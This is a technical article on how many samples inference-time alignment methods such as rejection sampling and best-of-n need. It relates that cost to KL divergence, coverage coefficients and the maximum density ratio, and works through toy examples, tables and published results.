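# The sampling cost of inference-time alignment as a function of KL divergence from the base model

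## What is sampled, and how its distance from the base model is measured

Inference-time alignment improves a language model's output without changing the model's weights. A program samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the scores to choose which one to return. In best-of-n, the most common version, it draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, it keeps drawing until a response passes a test. Developers use these methods to keep unsafe text from users, pick out correct solutions to maths problems, and collect good examples for later training. The amount of extra generation required depends on how far the wanted behaviour is from the model's ordinary behaviour, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For methods that select among whole responses, the number of draws grows roughly exponentially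 with this divergence.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but draws are easier to count if we treat the model as a probability distribution over complete responses. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model produces the response y given the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y and the probability of stopping after the last one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible responses of 500 tokens, which is too many to list, but a program can draw a response and compute its probability.

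The other ingredient is a reward r(x, y), a numerical score for the response. It may come from a model trained on human preferences or from a program such as a unit test or a proof checker. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time alignment using only these two parts. The algorithm may draw responses from the base model and look up their rewards and log-probabilities, and it must use the results to produce one good response. It cannot return a response that has zero probability under the base model, only change how often the others appear. The prompt x is fixed in most of what follows, so the notation omits it.

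### The objective and its optimum

Asking for the highest expected reward and nothing else has a bad solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, and that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy charges for every departure from the base model:

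J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses. The coefficient β > 0 is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective applies to human-preference rewards and to verifiable correctness, though the training algorithms used in practice optimise surrogates that only approximate it.

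The distribution that maximises J is the reward-tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that into J:

J(π) = β E_π[log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))] + β log Z − β E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π = π* is the unique optimum and the optimal value is β log Z. The proof needs Z to be finite, which holds whenever the reward is bounded above. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the same two-line argument. The formula is older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds it in control theory in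 the 2000s and in statistical physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

By the last line of the proof, a sampler that produces some other distribution π̂ falls short of the best possible J by exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this to treat optimising J and sampling approximately from π* as one problem. KL(π̂ ‖ π*) measures the sampler's error and is easy to confuse with the divergence in the objective, which measures distance from the base model. For the target, that distance is KL(π* ‖ π_ref), and it drives the sampling cost.

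Some requirements are either met or not, such as that a dialogue system never print a curse word or that a program pass its tests. Korbak and colleagues write the target as π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y)/Z, where b(y) is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. (Their text swaps the two values, evidently by mistake.) Z is then the probability that a draw from the base model passes, and π* is the base model conditioned on passing. This is the limit of the graded case as β goes to zero. If passing responses get a reward of 1 and failing ones 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the limit, only passing responses remain, in the same proportions to one another as under the base model.

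For example, suppose a toy model has three possible responses. If β = 1/ln 10 ≈ 0.434, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by ten, and the three weights sum to Z = 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Target probability | Target ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.321 | 0.357 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 10 | 0.321 | 3.57 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 0.357 | 35.7 |

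The target raises the expected reward from 0.11 to 1.04, still returns response A about a third of the time, and has J = 0.447. Always returning response C would give a reward of 2, but the penalty would cancel it, leaving J = 0, below the base model's 0.11.

### KL divergence in nats, over responses and over tokens

With natural logarithms the unit of KL divergence is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats, and the conversion matters because the figure is about to go into an exponent. For the toy target,

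KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = 0.321 × ln 0.357 + 0.321 × ln 3.57 + 0.357 × ln 35.7 ≈ 1.36 nats

The order of the arguments matters too. KL(π* ‖ π_ref) averages over the responses that the sampler has to produce. KL(π_ref ‖ π*) averages over the base model's responses instead, and is 0.78 nats in the toy model. Under a hard constraint, KL(π_ref ‖ π*) is infinite because the base model sometimes writes responses that have zero probability under the target, but KL(π* ‖ π_ref) stays finite as long as the base model sometimes satisfies the constraint.

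Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from the target gives the chain rule:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = Σ_h E[ KL( π*(· | y_<h) ‖ π_ref(· | y_<h) ) ]

Here y_<h is the part of the response before position h, and the stop symbol counts as a token. The average is over partial responses drawn from the target, and drawing them from the base model would give a different number. Small per-token differences add up with length. A target that differs from the base model by 0.01 nats per token, too little to notice at any one position, is 5 nats away over 500 tokens, and e^5 is about 148. A per-token figure is therefore of little use for estimating a sampling budget without a response length.

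No one can compute the sum over all responses exactly, so in practice the divergence is estimated. The obvious estimator draws responses from the first model and averages their log ratios. It is right on average, but it varies a lot from batch to batch and can even be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the chain rule to improve it, replacing the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The new estimator is still right on average, and its variance is never higher. In the paper's test, on the small model GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared.

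That technique needs the next-token probabilities of both models. A fine-tuned model supplies them, but a reward-tilted distribution that exists only as a formula does not. For the latter there is an identity that follows from the closed form:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_π*[r(y)]/β − log Z

The estimate of Z is the least reliable part, because rare responses can make up much of Z. In the toy model, response C contributes 1.0 of the total of 2.8, but a batch of 20 draws from the base model misses C 82% of the time, and the estimate is then about 1.8. An estimate from a small batch can therefore look stable even when it leaves out a large part of Z.

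A KL divergence averaged over prompts can understate the number of draws needed. Published figures are often such averages. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines both the divergence for a single prompt and its mean over a distribution of prompts. If one prompt needs 1 nat and another needs 9, the mean is 5 nats, which suggests about 148 draws per prompt if the number of draws grows like e^KL. The true average of e^1 and e^9 is about 4,050, nearly all of it due to the harder prompt.

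### The density ratio, and why KL divergence is not enough

The last column of the table is the density ratio, w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y). It records how many times more often the target must produce a response than the base model does. For a reward-tilted target it equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. KL divergence is the average of log w over the target, and the logarithm flattens large values. Two other summaries of w do not flatten them:

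- The maximum density ratio, C∞, is the largest value of w over all responses. In the toy model it is 35.7.
- The coverage coefficient, C, is the average of w under the target. In the toy model it is 0.321 × 0.357 + 0.321 × 3.57 + 0.357 × 35.7 ≈ 14.0.

Rohatgi and colleagues call C∞ the sequence-level coverage coefficient, while Huang and colleagues call it uniform coverage. The chi-squared divergence, as statisticians usually define it, is the variance of w over base-model draws, and C is one plus this divergence. Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their chi-squared divergence, so their values need to be doubled before adding one to get C.

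The three measures always come in the same order:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ log C ≤ log C∞

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the second holds because an average is at most the maximum. For the toy target, the three values are 1.36, 2.64 and 3.58 nats. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the three quantities are the Rényi divergences of order 1, 2 and infinity, and that Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

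The gaps are large on an exponential scale, where e^1.36 is 3.9, compared with 14.0 and 35.7. The gaps can be far larger for other targets. Suppose a target copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one particular response, which the base model produces once in a million draws. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but C is about 101 and C∞ is about 10,000. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee a small sampling budget. Whether the budget follows e^KL, C or C∞ depends on what the sampler has to achieve.

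Under a hard constraint, however, the three measures are equal, because every permitted response has the same ratio, one over the pass probability. Van Erven and Harremoës show this for conditioning on any event. If the toy model may return only B or C, the pass probability is 0.10, w is 10 for both, and all three measures equal ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. With graded rewards, Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general.

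### The unit of cost and the choices that set the budget

The unit of sampling is one full response drawn from the base model and scored once. Huang and colleagues likewise measure efficiency by N, the total number of responses for which the algorithm receives a likelihood and a reward. This count does not depend on the hardware or the size of the model, so it can be used to compare methods. However, a 5,000-token proof counts the same as a one-line answer, and a slow reward model the same as a fast one. Drawing 100 responses in parallel also counts the same as drawing 100 in sequence, though the user waits much longer for the latter. Anyone with a budget in money or seconds has to multiply N by their own cost or time per response.

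The required N depends first on the target. In the toy model, halving β raises the KL divergence from 1.36 to 4.06 nats and C∞ from 35.7 to 91. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from sampling from it, because either can fail on its own, and a large sampling budget doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) notes that sampling directly from the target π* is intractable because Z is a sum over all responses. Rejection sampling can produce exact samples without computing Z, but it takes many proposals, and *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible for strong tilts. Accepting some error in the output distribution allows a smaller N.

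A program can also select among partial responses as they are generated. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when a target is at most twice as likely as the base model to take any single step, its C∞ over H steps can reach 2^H. Selecting at each step can therefore take exponentially less computation than selecting among complete responses. However, it requires a good forecast of how each partial response will turn out, and exact forecasts are usually intractable.

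The remaining alternative is to train the model instead of selecting among its samples. Korbak and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and selection at generation time as two ways of approximating the same π*. Fine-tuning uses most of its compute once, before deployment, while selection uses extra compute on every prompt, so the comparison depends on the number of prompts served as well as the divergence.

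## Counting samples for a hard constraint

Under a hard constraint, the target is π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y)/Z, where b(y) marks passing responses with a 1 and Z is the share of the base model's responses that pass. Every response that the target can produce has the same density ratio, 1/Z, so the KL divergence is the average of a constant:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = −log Z, and so 1/Z = exp(KL)

In rejection sampling, each draw passes with probability Z, so the expected number of draws is 1/Z, which is exactly e^KL.

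The returned response also follows the target exactly. The probability that draw k is the first to pass and equals y is (1 − Z)^(k−1) π_ref(y) b(y). Summing over k gives π_ref(y) b(y)/Z, which is π*(y). According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all passing responses. In an example from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass, the first is still 100 times more likely after filtering.

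They also show that no distribution that always passes is closer to the base model than π*. For any such distribution p,

KL(p ‖ π_ref) = KL(p ‖ π*) − log Z

A model that never fails the test is therefore at least −log Z nats away from the base model, however its developers produced it.

### Waiting times and the largest feasible divergence

The number of draws until the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/Z. The probability that N draws all fail is (1 − Z)^N, or about e^(−NZ) when Z is small, so a budget of 1/Z draws fails about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/Z draws, and 99% takes about 4.6/Z. Collecting k accepted responses takes k/Z draws on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no fixed number of draws guarantees a success. A deployed system therefore needs a cap and a fallback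 response.

The times in this table assume a throughput of 1,000 complete responses per second, or 500,000 tokens per second for 500-token responses.

| Share passing, Z | KL (nats) | Average draws | Draws for a 95% chance | Time for those draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

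With a throughput of R responses per second and a time limit of T seconds, the largest divergence that still leaves a 95% chance of success is ln(RT/3). At 1,000 responses per second, this is 9.9 nats for a one-minute limit, 17.2 nats for a day and 23.1 nats for a year. Exact sampling therefore becomes infeasible below a pass rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a user who waits one minute, and below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a batch job that runs for a day. Ten times as much hardware raises the largest divergence by only 2.3 nats. These figures assume that Z is known, and estimating a very small Z also takes a lot of computation.

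Because divergence adds up over tokens, long responses reach the limit quickly. If a model has a 99% chance of keeping to a required format at each token, 0.66% of its 500-token responses pass, and 0.0043% of its 1,000-token responses do.

### Drawing from a trained proposal

Because the base model and the test fix Z, a sampler can raise its acceptance rate only by drawing from something else. The distribution it draws from is the proposal. In the method of Kim and colleagues, called GUARD, the proposal is a model trained to pass the test more often, and a filter discards whatever still fails. Write q for the proposal, Z_q for the share of its responses that pass, and q_b for the distribution of its responses after filtering:

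q_b(y) = q(y) b(y)/Z_q

The distribution q_b has the same form as the target, with q in place of the base model, so by the earlier argument KL(q_b ‖ q) = −log Z_q. The average number of draws is now 1/Z_q.

The filtered output always passes the test, but it follows π* only if the proposal preserves the base model's relative probabilities among passing responses. In the toy model from the previous section, let the test accept B and C, whose base probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01. Then π* returns B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Suppose training produces a proposal with probability 0.2 on A and 0.4 on each of B and C. The acceptance rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but the filter returns B and C equally often, because it removes A without correcting the ratio of B to C.

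The two effects add up. For a passing response, π*(y)/q(y) equals π*(y)/q_b(y) divided by Z_q. Taking logarithms and averaging over the target gives the main theorem of the paper:

KL(π* ‖ q) = KL(π* ‖ q_b) − log Z_q

Kim and colleagues derive this equation from a Pythagorean identity for KL divergence, in which divergences take the place of squared side lengths. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second is the logarithm of the average number of draws per accepted response. In the toy example, the distortion is 0.368 nats and the sampling term is 0.223, for a total of 0.591. Neither term can be negative, so a proposal within 1 nat of the target needs at most e ≈ 2.7 draws per accepted response on average, and its filtered output is at most 1 nat from the target.

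Training alone cannot generally bring KL(π* ‖ q) to zero. Fine-tuning never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so forbidden responses remain possible. Matching π* can also be computationally hard. Suppose a base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a test checks the solution. A token-by-token model of π* would write only solvable puzzles, so we could tell whether a puzzle has a solution from the probability the model assigned to it. For some families of puzzles, no fast algorithm can decide this if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Kim and colleagues conclude that for some base models and tests, no efficient token-by-token model matches π*.

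The paper compares three ways of building an approximate proposal. Prompting adds an instruction, such as a request to include the required word. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the base-model responses that pass, but these are scarce. At a pass rate of 0.0023, 800,000 draws give about 1,840 examples. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws from the current proposal instead, and increases the probability of each passing response in proportion to π*(y)/q(y). On average these updates reduce KL(π* ‖ q), and as the proposal improves, more of its draws pass and become usable for training. The best results came from a warm start, in which 10,000 draws from the prompted base model supply the first training examples.

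The experiments used two small models that are now old. Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories, had to continue a gloomy opening so that the last sentence scored above 0.98 on a sentiment classifier. The last three rows of the table show how much the samples overlap in five-token sequences, with higher values meaning more repetition.

| | Contains "amazing" | Positive ending |
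|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Average draws from the base model | 435 | 200 |
| Trained proposal's pass rate | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws from the trained proposal | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Repetition, exact target | 0.032 | 0.337 |
| Repetition, trained proposal after filtering | 0.040 | 0.344 |
| Repetition, prompted base model after filtering | 0.156 | 0.554 |

In the "amazing" experiment, the base model is about 6.1 nats from the target and the trained proposal is about 1.5 nats away, of which 0.88 is sampling cost and 0.633 is distortion. Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, without any training, but its output was much further from the target. The prompted model tended to write "amazing" near the beginning and then continue with generic text, while in the exact samples the word appeared throughout the text.

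Kim and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs only one draw instead of 435. It samples a response from the base model and forces "amazing" as the last token if the word has not yet appeared. Its output distribution was 6.06 nats from the target, nearly the same distance as the base model's, because the shortcut produces responses with the word in a natural position no more often than the base model does.

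Training the "amazing" proposal took 800,000 draws and saves about 433 draws per accepted response, so it reduces the total number of draws only after roughly 1,850 accepted responses. This estimate leaves out the compute for the weight updates. Measuring the distortion also takes many draws. Kim and colleagues needed about a million from the base model to collect 2,300 exact samples for the comparison. At a pass rate of 10⁻⁶, a million draws would yield one exact sample on average, so this check is least practical for the constraints that most need a trained proposal.

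### Later methods for rare constraints

Some proposals raise the acceptance rate without distorting the output distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) assumes a checker, such as a programming language's grammar, that can identify partway through a response which next tokens would make passing impossible. After each draw, the sampler records the dead ends along the path and removes their probability from later draws. If it has ruled out 90% of the base model's probability, every response that can still pass becomes ten times as likely, so their relative probabilities do not change and the output is exact. Masking forbidden tokens during generation does not preserve these relative probabilities.

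Their method needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid XML files, while plain rejection sampling did not reach 100 within 2,000. For 100 distinct valid molecules, their method averaged 183 draws and rejection sampling averaged 793. The gain depends on detecting failure early. If a constraint concerns only the twentieth token, each rejected response rules out very little. In one database-testing task, no exact method reached 100 valid outputs within 2,000 draws from the Qwen models. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) also starts from rejection sampling as the simplest unbiased method and looks for better proposals.

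*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to GUARD and comes from a group with several of the same members. The constraint is that the Lean proof checker accepts a proof, and the base model is a 7-billion-parameter prover. The training method can minimise KL(π* ‖ q), as GUARD does, or move gradually towards KL(q ‖ π*), the direction implicit in ordinary reinforcement learning. KL(π* ‖ q) heavily penalises a proposal q for neglecting responses that the target π* produces, whereas KL(q ‖ π*) mostly penalises it for producing responses that the target does not.

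The choice of divergence affected how many attempts individual problems needed. Settings close to KL(q ‖ π*) gave a high success rate on a single attempt, but many problems that the base model could sometimes solve were no longer solved within 256 attempts. With a setting closer to KL(π* ‖ q), only three problems were lost in this way, and the model solved the most problems within 256 attempts. The average acceptance rate can therefore rise while the number of draws needed for a particular prompt grows beyond any practical budget. The evidence comes from 200 test problems and one base model, and the researchers caution that results may differ on other tasks.

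At much lower pass rates there is a problem with getting started, since neither the base model nor an early proposal produces a passing response to learn from. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid it by guiding the training with a separate graded score, which gives a signal even when every response fails. They want to estimate Z rather than return responses, so they correct for the changed proposal by weighting each passing draw by π_ref(y)/q(y). The variance of their estimate, divided by Z², is

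(1/N) [ (1 − Z_q)/Z_q + χ²(π* ‖ q_b)/Z_q ]

where χ² is the usual chi-squared divergence. As in GUARD, one term reflects how rarely the proposal passes and the other how far its passing responses are from the target. The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive than KL divergence to responses that the proposal neglects. On events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, with training compute included. The tests used small models, and precision was modest: with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. For pass rates near 10⁻⁴, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, obtain estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples, also with a changed proposal and reweighting.

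### When nothing passes, or everything that passes looks alike

If a large batch contains no accepted response, the test is the easiest thing to check, by running it on a handwritten response that should pass. The sampling settings can also be at fault. Top-k and nucleus sampling discard unlikely tokens at each step, which can reduce Z to exactly zero, and then no number of samples will produce an accepted response. Kim and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without such truncation in their "amazing" experiment to keep the base model's distribution intact.

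If the test and settings are sound, loosening the constraint saves the most samples, provided the application can tolerate it. For example, lowering the 0.98 threshold for a happy ending would admit more stories, and each tenfold increase in Z lowers the KL divergence by 2.3 nats. Changing the prompt takes very little effort and is worth trying before any training. Filtering the prompted model's output gives exact samples if the prompted model is treated as the new base model, but a developer who wants the original model's conditional distribution has to accept some distortion or correct for it. A trained proposal makes sense when the constraint is fixed and the system will need thousands of accepted responses.

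When accepted responses are near-copies of one another, the cause depends on how they were sampled. If they were drawn from the unmodified base model, the target itself is narrow, and only a different constraint or prompt will add variety. If they came from a changed proposal, training or prompting may have concentrated the probability on a few ways of passing. In an extreme case from Kruszewski and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, returned 16 identical proofs for one problem. When the base model passes often enough to provide a few exact samples, comparing the proposal's output with them can distinguish the two explanations. The proposal's own draws are weaker evidence because, as Yang and colleagues warn, stable weights on the observed responses do not show that the proposal covers those it has yet to produce.

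Retraining with KL(π* ‖ q) as the objective, or starting from a less restrictive prompt, can restore some of the variety. A sampler can also use extra draws to correct an existing proposal. Kim and colleagues tested quasi-rejection sampling, which accepts a passing response with probability min(1, π*(y)/(βq(y))) and so discards some of the responses that the proposal overproduces. A larger β brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate. Starting from a filtered proposal about 2 nats from the target, they halved the divergence with 1.36 times as many draws, but cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. They measured this divergence only through the position of "amazing" in the text, which gives a lower bound on the full divergence. The correction cannot recover a kind of response that the proposal almost never produces, because the sampler can accept only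 what it draws.

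## Counting samples for exact sampling with a graded reward

A graded reward seldom rules a response out altogether. In the toy model from the first section, the target still returns response A, which has the lowest reward, about a third of the time. A sampler therefore can't just wait for a good response to appear. It has to keep some draws of every kind, in the right proportions. Rejection sampling does this with a random test that depends on the reward. If r_max is the highest reward of any response that the base model can produce, the procedure is:

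1. Draw a response y from the base model and score it.
2. Accept y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).
3. If y fails the test, discard it and go back to step 1.

The sampler always accepts a response with the highest reward, and each drop of β in reward divides the chance of acceptance by e, about 2.7. In the toy model, it accepts every C, one in ten Bs and one in a hundred As.

The probability that a single draw equals y and passes is π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). Summing over all responses gives the acceptance rate:

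Σ_y π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = Z exp(−r_max/β) = 1/C∞

The last step holds because the density ratio, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, is largest where the reward is r_max. Dividing the probability of drawing and accepting y by the acceptance rate gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is π*(y), so the output is an exact sample from π*.

The waiting times for a hard constraint also apply here, except that the average number of draws is C∞ instead of 1/Z. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) states this result for any target and proposal, and notes that the accepted draws are independent. For the toy target, the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.028, or one accepted draw in every 35.7 on average.

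### Why exp(KL) underestimates the cost

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) never exceeds log C∞, so the acceptance rate is at most exp(−KL) and the sampler takes at least exp(KL) draws on average. It reaches this minimum only if every response the target can produce has the same density ratio, as under a hard constraint.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, a correct program gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and 1/β = 5. The tilt multiplies the weight of a correct program by e^5 ≈ 148, so Z = 0.99 + 0.01 × 148.4 ≈ 2.47, and the target returns a correct program 60% of the time. Then

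KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = 5 × 0.600 − ln 2.47 ≈ 2.09 nats

and exp(KL) is about 8. The density ratio of a correct program, however, is 148.4/2.47 ≈ 60, and rejection sampling takes 60 draws on average.

The higher figure can be checked without the formula. A correct program appears on average once in 100 draws, and 60% of the outputs have to be correct, so the sampler needs an average of at least 60 draws per output, even if the incorrect outputs required no draws. The KL divergence is lower because it also averages over the incorrect outputs. Their density ratio is 0.40, which has a negative logarithm, so including them lowers the average from 4.09 nats, the value for correct outputs alone, to 2.09.

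The size of the gap follows from two expressions. The logarithm of C∞ is r_max/β − log Z, and the KL divergence is E_π*[r]/β − log Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

log C∞ − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = (r_max − E_π*[r])/β

The gap in nats is the difference between the highest reward and the target's average reward, divided by β. In the coding example it is (1 − 0.6) × 5 = 2 nats, or a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The table gives the same example for other values of β. Its last column shows a common shortcut for estimating the number of samples needed, discussed below.

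| 1/β | Correct outputs | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Average draws, C∞ | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.33 | 1.4 | 17 | 20 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.09 | 8.1 | 60 | 148 |
| 7 | 92% | 3.94 | 51 | 92 | 1,097 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 95 | 99.6 | 22,026 |
| β → 0 | 100% | 4.61 | 100 | 100 | unbounded |

As β approaches zero, exp(KL) and C∞ both approach 100, the number of samples needed under the hard constraint that the program be correct. They converge because the shortfall in reward shrinks much faster than β does. The difference is largest at moderate tilts. With 1/β = 3, a developer who relied on exp(KL) would plan for one or two draws but need 17.

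The gap between exp(KL) and C∞ is wider for larger tasks. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* shows that the guaranteed number of draws for rejection sampling grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the density ratios of the dimensions multiply. The ratios also multiply if a response consists of five independent programs and the reward counts the correct ones. The KL divergence is then 5 × 2.09 ≈ 10.5 nats and exp(KL) is about 35,000, but C∞ is 60^5, or about 780 million. The number of draws still grows exponentially with the KL divergence, but nearly as fast as exp(2 KL) instead of exp(KL).

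As the first section showed, a single rare response can also widen the gap, and one fault in the scoring program can create such a response. Suppose that in the original coding example, a response that the base model produces once in a billion draws wrongly gets a reward of 2. C∞ rises from 60 to about 8,900, because the sampler now accepts an ordinary correct program only once in 148 times. Almost all of the extra draws are needed only to return the faulty response in its exact proportion, about nine times in a million.

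### A floor for any selection among base-model draws

Exact sampling needs C∞ draws on average even with a better acceptance rule. Consider any procedure that draws responses independently from the base model, decides after each draw whether to continue, and returns one of the responses drawn. Let N be the average number of draws and π̂ the distribution of the returned response.

The procedure can return y only if y has turned up. The probability that y turns up at least once is no greater than the average number of times it turns up. By Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms, that average is N π_ref(y). The identity requires that the decision to make another draw depend only on earlier draws, which is true of any procedure that can't see the future. Therefore

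π̂(y) ≤ N π_ref(y) for every response y

For exact sampling, π̂ equals π*, so N must be at least as large as every density ratio of the target, which means N ≥ C∞. Rejection sampling achieves N = C∞. Using the rewards more cleverly or comparing the draws can't lower the average number of draws any further.

The inequality also limits how far selection can move the output. If no response is more than N times as likely as under the base model, the average log ratio is at most log N:

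KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N

A budget of 1,000 draws per response can therefore take the output at most 6.9 nats from the base model, whatever the selection rule. Matching a fine-tuned model that is 10 nats away takes at least 22,000 draws, and possibly many more. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a tighter limit for the rule that picks among a fixed number N of draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). For rewards between 0 and R_max, the output's KL divergence from the base model is at most log(N/(1 + (N − 1) exp(−R_max/β))). This bound never exceeds log N, and it approaches R_max/β as N grows.

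The published proof of the floor comes from data compression. In channel simulation, a sender and a receiver share a sequence of random draws, and the sender transmits only the position of one draw, chosen so that the selected draw follows a target distribution. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (Goc and Flamich, 2024) proves that the sender must examine at least C∞ draws on average, where C∞ is 2 to the power of the Rényi divergence of order infinity in bits. The main theorem covers procedures that return the last draw they examine. An extension in the appendix covers procedures that can return any draw they have examined, as best-of-n does. *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025) cites the result as the established lower limit for such schemes.

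The KL divergence matters in this setting too, as a measure of message length. Goc and Flamich show that the sender's position carries at least KL bits of information. For greedy rejection sampling, a variant that accepts as early as the target distribution allows, it carries only slightly more, and the excess grows like the logarithm of the KL divergence. The message can be short even when the average search is long, because a sampler can finish quickly in most runs and take extremely long in a few. For example, the target from the first section copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise returns a one-in-a-million response. A sampler can return the first draw in 99% of runs and wait for the rare response in the others, so the typical run takes one draw while the average is about 10,000.

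The floor assumes that every draw is a complete response from the base model and that the output is one of these draws, unchanged. The trained proposals of the previous section avoid the floor by drawing from another distribution, and step-by-step guidance does so by selecting among partial responses. These methods need some knowledge of the particular problem to get below the floor. Goc and Flamich cite a result by Agustsson and Theis that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, any general-purpose algorithm for channel simulation takes at least on the order of exp(KL) steps.

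Returning several responses at once does not lower the minimum number of draws per response. If a procedure returns k different draws from the same sequence, the average number of returned copies of y is at most N π_ref(y). Dividing by k shows that a response picked at random from the k has a density ratio of at most N/k. Exact sampling therefore needs at least k C∞ draws in total. This version of the bound is useful for checking procedures that keep the best part of a fixed pool.

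### What exp(R_max/β) does and does not give

A developer who knows the range of the rewards and the value of β, but not Z, may want a quick estimate of C∞. Huang and colleagues remark that for rewards between 0 and R_max the density ratio of the KL-regularised target is at least exp(R_max/β), and that rejection sampling therefore needs at least about that many queries. The inequality should run the other way. With no negative rewards, every weight exp(r/β) is at least 1, so Z is at least 1 and

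C∞ = exp(r_max/β)/Z ≤ exp(R_max/β)

The figure is an upper limit, which the cost approaches when high rewards are so rare that Z stays close to 1. In the table, exp(1/β) is almost exact at 1/β = 1 but 221 times too high at 1/β = 10. The remark is a sound warning about the worst case, because the range of the rewards doesn't rule out a base model whose samples almost never get a high reward.

For a reward of 0 or 1, a better estimate also uses the base success rate p. The acceptance rate is p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β), so the average number of draws is at most the smaller of 1/p and exp(1/β), and at least half that value. For graded rewards, the share of base-model responses whose reward is within β of r_max can replace p. Each of these responses is accepted with probability at least 1/e, so C∞ is at most e divided by that share. If one response in a thousand is within β of r_max, the average is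 at most about 2,718 draws.

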